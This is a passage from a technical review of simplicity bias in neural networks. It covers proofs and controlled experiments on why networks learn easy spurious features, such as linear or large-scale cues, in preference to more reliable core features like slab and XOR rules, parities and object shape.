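The two terms in the second equation come from examples with slab values of +1 and −1. Both kinds have the label +1, so they push w₂ in opposite directions, and w₂ changes only to the extent that the unit is active more often on one kind than the other. With S = 1, w₂ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0, the bracket is 2 for the linear weight and 0.08 for the slab weight, a ratio of 25. When w₁ has grown to 3, the brackets are 2 and 0.0009, a ratio of more than 2,000. A large linear weight makes the unit active on almost every example with the label +1, whatever its slab value, and this removes the difference that drives the slab weight.

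Shah and colleagues' Theorem 1 follows this process until the margins approach 1. It assumes that

- the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√k, where k is the number of hidden units, so that only the first layer learns;
- the first-layer weights start very small and random;
- the number of training examples is at least of order d², and each batch contains a fixed fraction of them.

With high probability, the trained network makes almost no errors on new data from the same source. Every unit has a linear weight of size about 2/√k, while its slab weight is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d) and has hardly moved from its starting value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is therefore about √d times larger, or about 100 times larger with 10,000 inputs. The result also holds for networks with far more hidden units than inputs, so a lack of units does not explain the small slab weights.

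In this proof, every training example contributes its full gradient until the margins pass 1, but the contributions to the slab weight cancel, so the network does not learn to rely on the slab feature. Gradient starvation plays a part only at the end. Once the margins pass 1, the hinge loss has zero gradient, and the slab weight cannot grow any further.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the result to a wider class of data. The features need only be independent of one another given the label. One feature must be linear, and any number of the others can require a nonlinear boundary. They analyze infinitely wide networks with both layers trained on the logistic loss, and prove that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature.

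The proof requires the linear feature to stay at least 1 away from zero, on a scale where the other features take the values −1, 0 and +1. The final network contains two types of hidden unit, one for each label, and at that distance each type outputs zero on examples of the opposite label. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version for the kernel regime, in which the hidden units hardly change during training. This version covers only a specific slab dataset and requires the linear feature to be at least 7 away from zero. Its conclusion is also weaker, because the other features may change the size of the output, though not the predicted label.

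According to Morwani and colleagues, the network that ignores the complex features has the largest possible margin, whereas Shah and colleagues describe the same behaviour as giving up margin. The descriptions differ because Morwani and colleagues measure margin by the network's outputs at a fixed weight size, while Shah and colleagues measure how far an input has to move to cross the decision boundary. A boundary that used both features could lie further from the data and still require larger weights.

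### Strength against reliability in a near tie

With minority examples in the data, the spurious feature has to make up for its errors. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same hidden units to every patch of an input. One patch carries a core feature of strength β_c, another carries a spurious feature of strength β_s, and the rest are noise. Each hidden unit cubes its response to each patch. From the growth rates, Deng and colleagues conclude that the network learns the spurious feature first when

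β_s³(1 − 2m) > β_c³.

The toy linear model had the same condition without the cubes. At m = 0.25, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.26 times as strong as the core feature in this network, compared with twice as strong in the linear model. Strength therefore matters more relative to reliability here, although the exact power depends on using a cubic unit.

Cubing also widens a small lead, because each feature's weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If two weights start at 0.01 and one has a 20% lower growth coefficient, that weight has reached only 0.048 when the other reaches 1. The theorem itself assumes that the spurious feature is much stronger than the core feature, and it covers only the early part of training. At the end of that period, the network's predictions follow the spurious feature, and the core feature's weight is still near its starting value.

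### A spurious feature in competition with XOR

Deng and colleagues assume that the spurious feature is stronger. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, instead give all inputs the same scale, so any preference has to come from the difference in complexity. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The spurious feature, x₃, equals the label except in a share m of examples, and the other d − 3 numbers are random.

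| x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

No linear model can compute XOR, but four ReLU units can. Two of them detect whether x₁ − x₂ is positive or negative, and the other two do the same for x₁ + x₂. The table shows that x₁ − x₂ has the same structure as the slab feature, since it is 2 or −2 for one label and 0 for the other. The cancellation that held back the slab weight therefore also affects XOR.

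LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch, and they draw new examples for every batch. Each hidden unit starts with a random input weight vector of small length θ and an output weight a equal to θ or −θ. Their proof divides training into three phases.

**Alignment of signs.** At the start, the network's output is close to zero and each unit is active on about half of the inputs. The push on a unit's weight for x₃, written w₃, is then proportional to

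a(½ − m).

This push has the same sign as a. A unit with a positive output weight raises the output whenever it is active, and x₃ = +1 usually comes with the label +1, so the loss falls if the unit becomes more active when x₃ = +1. About half of the units start with w₃ and a of opposite signs. But a typical starting value of w₃ is only about θ/√d, and the push is of order θ, so all of these weights soon cross zero. After that, w₃ and a have the same sign in every unit, and each makes the other grow faster.

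**The head start.** Let s be the length of a unit's weights along the XOR direction that suits its output weight, which is x₁ − x₂ for positive a and x₁ + x₂ for negative a. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the changes per step of size η are

change in |w₃| ≈ η(|w₃| + θ),

change in s ≤ η(s + θ/√d).

The weights on both features can grow geometrically, because each update contains a term proportional to the weight itself. The spurious feature also pushes every unit by an amount of order θ from the first step, whereas the pushes towards XOR cancel unless the unit already leans to one side. A random vector of length θ in d dimensions has a component of only about θ/√d in any given direction, so with 10,000 inputs the spurious feature starts about 100 times ahead. This growth phase is too short for XOR to catch up, and by its end the output has the same sign as x₃ on nearly every input.

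**Suppression.** The last phase takes up most of the training time. Majority examples now have margins close to some value γ and minority examples have margins close to −γ, where γ is an average of the squared spurious weights. The spurious weight changes by about

ηw₃(1 − m − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)))

per step, so its growth slows as γ rises. The change in s is at most of order

η·w₃²·e^(−γ)·s,

plus a small constant term. Since w₃² is of the same order as γ, the growth rate of XOR is limited to about γe^(−γ), leaving out constants. This is 0.37 at γ = 1, 0.034 at γ = 5 and 0.0005 at γ = 10. LaBonte and Muthukumar thereby derive gradient starvation in a network whose hidden units change during training, which the linearised proof could not do.

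Their main theorem is that, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples. The training data would have been enough to learn XOR if there were no spurious feature. They build on an earlier proof that, in that case, the same type of network learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. The new theorem applies to about as many examples with one choice of starting weights and to far more with much smaller starting weights, and the network fails to learn XOR in both cases.

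The theorem requires the minority share m to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. This condition comes from the update for w₃, which is positive only while e^(−γ) is larger than about m. The proof follows γ until it reaches about log(log d), where e^(−γ) is about 1/log d, so m must be smaller than that. Any fixed m, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, violates the condition once d is large enough. The first two phases do not depend on the condition, so LaBonte and Muthukumar can prove that for any fixed m below one half, the spurious feature comes to dominate the output early in training. They do not prove whether it stays dominant for fixed m.

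### When XOR could overtake the spurious feature

With a fixed minority share, the pushes on the spurious weight eventually balance. The majority pushes it up with a force of (1 − m)/(1 + e^γ), and the minority pushes it down with a force of m/(1 + e^(−γ)). The two are equal at

γ* = log((1 − m)/m).

At m = 0.05, this margin is 2.94. Each majority example then has a factor of 0.05 and each minority example a factor of 0.95, so each group exerts a total force of 0.0475. These forces cancel on the spurious weight, but both push towards XOR, where they add up to 2m(1 − m).

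LaBonte and Muthukumar use this balance to estimate when XOR would overtake the spurious feature in an idealised network with a single representative neuron. They assume that the neuron's output weight is as large as its spurious weight, which at the balance point is √γ*. If the XOR weight starts at a small value w₀, it grows geometrically at the rate R = 2m(1 − m)γ* and equals the spurious weight at

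τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R.

Time here is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives the following values.

| Minority share m | Balance margin γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

Reducing the minority share tenfold lengthens the wait by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. XOR still eventually dominates in all three, which suggests that a small but fixed minority share delays the core feature rather than excluding it. This is consistent with the main theorem, which describes the network after a particular amount of training and does not cover longer training.

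The reduction to one neuron also produces an artefact. At m = 0.45, where the spurious feature is nearly useless, the formula gives a crossing time of 38, three times as long as at m = 0.1. This happens because the formula assumes that the output weight equals the spurious weight. When both are small, the XOR weight grows slowly. In a full network, the output weight would not have to be small just because the spurious weight is, so the formula is informative only when the minority is small.

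Even at m = 0.1, the formula seems to disagree with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation, in which the spurious feature dominates and XOR remains suppressed. The simulation has 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and a step size of 0.05, so a crossing time of 13 would mean about 250 steps. The starting point explains part of the discrepancy. In the simulation, each unit's whole input weight vector starts with length 0.01, and its XOR part starts nearer 0.001, which raises τ* to about 18. The formula also assumes that the spurious weight starts at its balance value of 1.48. Growing from 0.01 to that value at a rate of ½ − m = 0.4 takes about another 12 units of time, which brings the total to roughly 600 steps.

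The remaining uncertainty is in the equation for XOR, because the proof gives only an upper bound on how fast the XOR weight grows, and the idealised model treats that bound as the actual speed. The true speed can be much lower. When a unit's spurious weight dominates its other weights, x₃ alone decides whether the unit is active, so the effects of examples with x₁ − x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = −2 on the XOR weight almost cancel. The formula is therefore more reliable as evidence that the delay lengthens as the minority shrinks than as a prediction of when the crossing happens.

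In simulations with larger minority shares, XOR does emerge. The spurious weights first rise and then fall, which weakens the suppression, and several units learn XOR at around step 500. For large enough m, the network eventually classifies both majority and minority examples correctly. It still keeps the spurious feature, and its units split into some with large XOR weights and others with large spurious weights, a pattern that Qiu, Kuang and Goel had already found in experiments. No proof yet covers this later stage in a network with many units.

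### How far the proofs reach

The theorems about networks that form new features all concern two layers of weights. *Gradient Starvation* allows any number of layers, but only by treating the network as linear in its weights. Morwani and colleagues explain that their proof depends on earlier results about where training ends in very wide two-layer networks, and that researchers lack an equally clear account for deeper ones. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics may be a more general mechanism. In these dynamics, training repeatedly slows near a point where the gradient almost vanishes, then moves on to a more complex solution. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists this as a proposed explanation of simplicity bias across architectures, and notes that the literature uses several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity.

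The proofs also use different definitions of simplicity. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs, Morwani and colleagues count the directions in the input that affect the output, and LaBonte and Muthukumar compare a linear feature with a product of two inputs. x₃ is simpler than XOR under all three definitions, but it is less clear how to apply any of them to a forest background and a bird's shape.

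Changing the optimiser can change which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple*, whose experiments compared gradient descent with Adam, also proves this for a two-layer ReLU network and clusters of points arranged much like the slab data. Gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the linear feature. Sign gradient descent, which is Adam without its running averages, uses only the sign of each gradient, so a gradient of 0.0009 moves a weight as far as a gradient of 2. It turns the units with positive output weights towards diagonals that give the linear and slab features equal weight.

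The loss in that proof is −M, which has the same slope at every margin, so gradient starvation cannot occur. The linear rule that gradient descent learns must therefore have another cause, which supports cancellation as a separate mechanism. This choice of loss also limits what the proof implies about Adam in practice. With the usual classification loss, Adam did not restore the curved boundary in the crescent experiment. *The Rich and the Simple* analyses Adam with its running averages only in a simpler case, in which the clusters shrink towards points and the network is infinitely wide.

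The theory of Muon does not yet cover networks with nonlinear hidden units. *To Use or not to Use Muon* extends the analysis from linear layers to linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. In this setting, gradient descent learns the mechanism's parallel parts, called heads, one after another, while a simplified Muon learns them all together. But the analysis does not include a spurious feature.

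The data in the theorems are very unlike photographs. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof still holds if the inputs are rotated, so the spurious feature need not be a single coordinate, but the coordinates before rotation must be +1 or −1. The proof also allows only one core feature and one spurious feature. Because every batch contains new examples, the network cannot memorise the minority examples, and it gets nearly all of them wrong both during and after training. The standard Waterbirds network did fit its minority examples, so the theorem does not describe that network at the end of training.

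Even the simulations do not meet the theorem's conditions, taken literally. With 100 inputs and all unspecified constants set to 1, the theorem would require more than 2,000 hidden units and batches of about 10 billion examples. The simulation at m = 0.1 used 10 units and batches of 5,000. It adds evidence that the spurious feature can dominate in much smaller networks, but the proof does not cover them.

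Morwani and colleagues come closest to testing a theorem on real images. They froze a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 outputs. On Waterbirds, the new network's predictions depended almost entirely on three directions in those outputs. Replacing everything outside the three directions with values from another picture lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. Replacing the three directions instead lowered it to 62.5%, about the level expected by chance when roughly three quarters of the birds are landbirds. A second network, trained without those directions, still reached high accuracy, so the first had not used all the useful information in the outputs. The test does not identify what the three directions represent, and they may combine the background with the bird itself.

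## Controlled experiments that set ease against reliability

The proofs for nonlinear networks cover networks with two layers of weights and inputs made up of a few simple features. Researchers can test for the same preference in deeper networks and on images, but they need to know how reliable each feature is and how hard it is to compute, so they build the training data themselves and set both properties in advance. They then train a network in the usual way and scramble one feature at a time in the test data to see which features the network uses.

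### How to tell which feature a network uses

Scrambling a feature means replacing its value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example, much as Morwani and colleagues did with the three directions in their Waterbirds test. If accuracy on a two-class task falls to 50%, the network was relying on that feature, and if accuracy stays the same, the feature made no difference to its answers.

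However, scrambling a feature that contributes only slightly to the output may not change accuracy. In the one-layer model with feature scales of 3 and 1, the core feature supplied 10% of the output. Scrambling it keeps the output between 0.8 and 1 times the true label, so the answer never changes and accuracy would stay at 100%, even though the model uses the feature. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the raw outputs before and after scrambling, and conclude that a network ignores a feature only if these outputs stay essentially the same.

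Other researchers use pictures in which two features conflict, such as a boat's outline filled with a chair's texture. In an influential experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on ImageNet photographs mostly classified such pictures by texture, while people mostly used shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that these pictures show which feature a network favors when two conflict, not how much it depends on each one. The texture also spilled into the background, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did.

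Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed out the texture, but only 28% after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. Shuffling also creates unnatural edges between the pieces, which may explain part of the drop. However, people kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

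### Equally reliable features

Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for a single slab feature, but their experiments used as many as 249. Each was a five-slab feature, in which the two labels alternate across five intervals, so a rule based on it needs four thresholds. The data also had one linear feature, and any one feature was enough to determine the label. After they trained a network with 2,000 hidden units, they scrambled all 249 slab features at once, and its outputs separated the two labels as well as before. Scrambling only the linear feature reduced the separation to chance.

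Such networks could learn the slab features when Shah and colleagues removed the linear one, reaching 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. The networks also preferred the easiest feature when none was linear. When that feature was a five-slab and the others were seven-slabs, they used only the five-slab.

For a version with images, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to small photographs, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and scrambling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. Yet the photographs were informative, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there were no digits. The researchers also looked for a single small change to the pixels that would mislead a network on many images, and 99.3% of the change they found fell on the digit.

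*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that a method based on a network's top-ranked components finds networks that use the photograph. The digit-only result therefore reflects standard training, not a limit on what these networks can represent.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. In some training sets colour and shape each predicted the label, and in others shape and texture did. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal activations to see how well it could recover each feature. It recovered colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, in both architectures they tried. In one of them, AlexNet, shape was harder to recover from some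 layers after training than before, although shape predicted the label perfectly.

In untrained networks with random weights, decoders recovered the features in the same order, with colour best, then shape, then texture. Any single pixel of the object shows its colour, but recognising its shape requires combining many pixels. Texture was the hardest to recover in these artificial images, but it need not be in photographs, where a texture may be coarser or cover a larger area.

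### Less reliable features that still win

Hermann and Lampinen tested ease against reliability using inputs of 32 binary numbers. Half of the numbers encoded an easy feature, which a linear model can extract, and the other half encoded a hard feature, which requires an XOR computation. They fixed the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's between 0.5 and 1. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then scrambled each feature in turn to measure how much the network relied on it. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy feature's predictivity was low, but it already preferred the easy feature at a predictivity of 0.8, below the hard feature's 0.9.

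This preference lowers accuracy. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 26% of examples, with the hard feature right on 18% and the easy one on 8%. The best rule therefore follows the hard feature whenever they disagree, and it is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the easy feature. In a training set of 256, however, the hard feature is right in about 46 of the disagreements and the easy one in about 20, which is not much evidence for learning XOR.

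The outcome can differ with more data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, ran a similar test with parity features, which generalise XOR and depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. About half of a feature's bits count and the rest are noise, so a feature with more bits is harder to learn. One feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85. The other had between 6 and 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both an ordinary feed-forward network and a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination. But Paren's data contained no linear feature, and he used Adam-type optimisers where Hermann and Lampinen used plain gradient descent, so more data alone might not have changed their result.

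Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple linear feature and several harder features that were perfectly reliable. The linear feature was informative for 90% of examples and close to zero for the other 10%, where its sign was no better than a guess, so its predictivity was 0.95. The harder features were seven-slabs, each with a predictivity of 1. Networks of six different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and scrambling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. A shortage of data does not explain this result, because there were enough examples for networks to learn the slabs perfectly when the linear feature was absent. Shah and colleagues had also searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay for the settings that gave the best accuracy.

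The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, more than the linear feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the remaining examples in a way that did not generalize, as the standard Waterbirds network seems to have done with its minority examples. The exceptions here also push the networks away from the easy feature less than those in Waterbirds do, because the feature gives almost no signal on them, whereas the background in a minority Waterbirds picture strongly indicates the wrong label.

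An easier feature does not always keep a model from learning a more reliable one. In the images with three features, Hermann and Lampinen also tried tasks in which one feature determined the label and another matched it in at most 90% of images. Decoders always recovered the fully reliable feature better after training than before.

### Reliability and ease as separate settings

The easy and hard features in these experiments differ in form, so it is hard to say how much easier one is than the other. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave both features the same form and varied predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, both drawn from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other. A larger μ makes the sign of the value a better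 guide to the label, with predictivity rising from 0.85 at μ = 1.04 to 0.9 at μ = 1.28.

To set the availability, they multiply each value by a scale α and spread it across 100 input numbers:

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Only the ratio of the scales matters. They can also make a feature harder to extract by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters the input.

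Some reliance on the shortcut is correct here, since each feature carries information the other lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the network with the best possible classifier. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and the correlation they used, that classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut value. They test the network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and measure how closely its answers follow the sign of z_s, minus how closely they follow the sign of z_c. The shortcut bias is this difference for the network minus the same difference for the best classifier. A bias of zero means the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does.

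In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks preferred the feature with the larger scale when the core and shortcut features both had a predictivity of 0.9. If the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the larger-scale feature even when it was less predictive. With a scale ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut. With a ratio of 32 and equal predictivities, the bias was larger for networks with ReLU or other nonlinear units than for networks with linear ones. Passing the core feature through more random layers than the shortcut also increased the bias.

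The image version of the experiment used area in place of scale. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that object was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than the animals in front of them, so area may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

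Hermann and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while raising the background's. Accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted fell much more steeply than it would for the best possible classifier. It recovered when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Because they changed the background's availability directly, these results are stronger evidence that availability matters than a comparison between existing datasets would be.

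### Why linear models showed almost no bias

Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models, whereas in the two-weight example a threefold difference in scale gave the spurious feature 90% of the output. The results differ because the two features in that example fit the training data exactly equally well, so the solution depended on the path of gradient descent. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, each feature has its own noise, so the features sometimes disagree and a single linear rule has the lowest loss. Scale does not change that rule, because a weight 64 times smaller cancels an input 64 times larger.

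Scale still affects how quickly the model reaches the best rule. With squared loss, equal predictivities of 0.9 and a scale ratio of 64, one direction of learning is about 15,000 times slower than the other. A linear model trained with plain gradient descent would therefore be biased if training stopped early. The small bias in the experiment indicates that training came close to the best rule. A large nonlinear network can fit the same noisy examples in many ways, so the loss again does not determine which solution it learns.

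Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account, based on the neural tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network. They ask how the predictions would change, apart from their overall size, if the scale of one feature changed slightly. For a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to both features. For a ReLU network, they are more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s·μ_s > α_c·μ_c.

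If μ stands for predictivity as it does in the experiments, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 would outweigh a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once its scale was 1.24 times the core feature's. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 would need a scale 5.1 times the core feature's.

These numbers are only a rough guide. To make the calculation possible, Hermann and colleagues replace the kernel with a quadratic approximation and let the bell curves become so narrow that both features match the label nearly every time, however small μ is. The theorem thus describes features that are almost equally reliable, and μ acts like part of the scale. The two sensitivities also first differ in the ninth derivative, so the result shows the direction of the bias but not that it is large.

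The theorem for linear networks does not contradict the two-weight example. When the bell curves are very narrow, the linear kernel can learn only one pattern, which is proportional to

α_s²·μ_s·z_s + α_c²·μ_c·z_c.

The change of scale in the theorem multiplies this whole pattern by a constant, so the measured sensitivity is zero for both features. But when the scales are 3 and 1 and the values of μ are equal, the pattern weights the features 9 to 1, as gradient descent did in the example.

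### Transformers and pretrained vision models

Paren also gave networks five easy features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, and a hard one that determined the label. With 8,000 training examples, the feed-forward network and the transformer both fitted the data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the hard feature once it had 10 bits or more, or 14 bits when the easy features had only two bits each. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the feed-forward network did better, but the transformer often did worse. The easy features may not fully explain the transformer's difficulty, because in a shorter run without any competing features, it also failed to learn parities of more than 10 bits from new examples.

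In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings in which they had flipped some bits at random. They measured a rule's simplicity by its sensitivity, the sum over all bits of the chance that flipping that bit changes the output. A rule that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, and XOR of two bits has a sensitivity of 2. For many randomly chosen rules, the transformers predicted the noisy examples nearly as well as possible without recovering the true rule behind the labels. In some of these cases, a simpler rule is the best predictor on noisy inputs, so even an optimal predictor would miss the true rule. But Peters and colleagues also built cases in which a wrong rule predicted the noisy examples about as well as the true one, and the transformers could settle on the wrong rule.

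In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. The object always determined the label, and they varied how often the texture matched that label. In one experiment they trained linear classifiers on seven fixed image representations, including those of the large pretrained models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. In another they trained two smaller networks from scratch. They counted how often each classifier followed the texture when it conflicted with the object.

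| Minority share m | Followed texture, fixed representations | Followed texture, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (texture matches by chance) | 5% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 75% |
| 0 | 86% | 100% |

At m = 0.25, the networks trained from scratch mostly followed the less reliable feature, while the classifiers on fixed pretrained representations mostly did not. This is probably because the pretrained representations already made the objects easy to recognise. The networks trained from scratch identified only 31% of the objects in conflicting pictures, even when the texture was useless. When the texture always matched, however, pretraining did little to prevent reliance on it.

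Şirin, Hou and colleagues found a similar preference without adding a feature to the data in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026). They studied images such as tissue samples, fabrics and terrain, where fine detail matters more than outlines. Networks trained from scratch based most of their decisions on low frequencies, the gradual changes of brightness and colour across a picture. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On the tissue images, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%.

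Removing information cannot improve the best possible classifier, so the original networks must have made poor use of the fine detail. Şirin and colleagues also normalised each version of the images separately. Low frequencies contain most of an image's energy, so removing them increased the amplitude of the fine detail after normalisation, which may have made it more available.

Removing low frequencies from the terrain images had mixed effects on classifiers built on large pretrained models. It raised accuracy by up to 1.5% with DINOv2, had little effect at first with the larger DINOv3, and sharply lowered accuracy with CLIP. The pretrained parts stayed fixed, so CLIP could not adapt to the altered images. The drop in accuracy shows that CLIP relies on low frequencies, but it doesn't show whether they had kept CLIP from learning better features.

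### Which measure of ease predicts the winner

Saying that networks use a feature because it is easy is circular if "easy" only means that networks end up using it. A useful measure of ease has to be available before training determines which feature the network uses. The proofs already used several definitions of simplicity, but Paren expects the measures to correlate outside specially constructed cases.

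| Measure of ease | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces in the decision boundary | A known rule for each feature | Hard to apply to photographs |
| Scale or area | Control over the input | Compares only features of the same form |
| Decodability before training | An untrained network and a decoder | Depends on the architecture and starting weights |
| Time to learn | A separate training run for each feature | Relies on the training process it should explain |
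| Complexity score from a trained network | The finished network | Training has already changed the score |

The number of linear pieces correctly predicted which feature won in the slab experiments, and scale did so in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. Neither measure depends on the training result, nor do sensitivity and description length, the measure that Marty and colleagues use, but they all require a precise description of each feature. Decodability before training can also be measured in photographs, and it matched the networks' preferences in both the coloured shapes and the XOR experiment. These comparisons are few, however, and they test the order of the features rather than how much extra ease offsets a given loss of reliability.

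*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues, who measured how easily they could extract a feature from a pretrained language model. That measure and the evidence for the feature in the new training data, both known before further training, together predicted how much the feature influenced the model afterwards.

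Lim and colleagues' dogs-and-cats experiment is less clear in this respect. The randomly initialized network and the pretrained one each used the feature that was more available to it. But Lim and colleagues measured availability during the same training runs, when the networks were already learning to use one feature or the other.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study of this kind, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored a feature as simpler if a linear decoder could recover it from earlier layers of the network. Simple features, such as the colours of grass and sky, tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more to the network's decisions than complex ones, such as ears. However, important features also moved to earlier layers as training went on. A feature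 can therefore score as simple because the network came to rely on it, so the correlation between simplicity and importance cannot show which came first.

Networks usually learn simple features first, which makes the effects of simplicity and learning order hard to tell apart. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tried to separate them in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a network to predict an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, so it had to learn both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. Even when the network predicted both perfectly on new examples, the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

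Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap came from measuring with a decoder for the final answer, which misses the various intermediate steps a network can use to compute parity. Training the hard feature first and counting all the activity related to its four inputs eliminated the gap. Learning order and the number of ways to compute a feature therefore both seem to contribute.

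Lampinen and colleagues also found that a feature can be easy to learn without dominating a network's activations. In one set of image tasks, ResNets learned colour fastest and shape slowest, yet shape accounted for more of the variation in their activations. Image networks without a ResNet's skip connections, which carry information past some layers, showed the opposite pattern. Decoding features from a trained network is therefore an uncertain guide to which ones it uses, which weakens the evidence from Hermann and Lampinen's coloured shapes. Their XOR result avoids this problem because they tested it by scrambling the features.

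## Experiments on when training moves from the easy feature to the true rule

In a near tie, the minority examples contradict the spurious feature throughout training. A network that keeps using the feature has to memorise these examples or get them wrong, so it may later change to the core feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes such a change for coloured digits. The network quickly learns to use the colour and relies mainly on the digit itself only later in training. Other experiments measure how long the change takes, how much data it needs and when it fails to happen.

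### How long an easy feature delays the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured the delay using features of adjustable difficulty. Each input was a string of +1s and −1s. One group of these numbers determined the core feature, another determined the spurious feature, and the rest were noise. The core feature always gave the label, and the spurious feature matched the label in all but a share m of examples.

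In one version each feature was a parity, the product of all the numbers in its group. The time to learn a parity grows exponentially with the size of the group. In the other version the features were staircases. A staircase of three numbers depends on whether x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is negative, so a network can learn x₁ first and then add the longer products one at a time. Long staircases are therefore much easier to learn than long parities.

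The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and every batch contained new examples, so it could not memorise exceptions. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs (blocks of 10,000 examples) until the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, or 97.5% accuracy. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler, but even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one caused some delay. The minority share made little difference until it fell to about 0.2, and below that the training time rose steeply. Even at a minority share of 0.01, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

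This outcome depends on the supply of new examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many runs on the parity task ended with a low correlation to the core feature. A network can memorise the exceptions in a fixed set, after which they no longer push it towards the true rule.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the steep rise below m = 0.2. One is that the spurious feature has the larger gradient at the start of training only if it correlates strongly enough with the label. But their formula for parities puts this threshold at a higher m. With 21 inputs, a spurious parity of 4 numbers and a core parity of 10, the spurious inputs have the larger initial gradient whenever m is below about 0.475.

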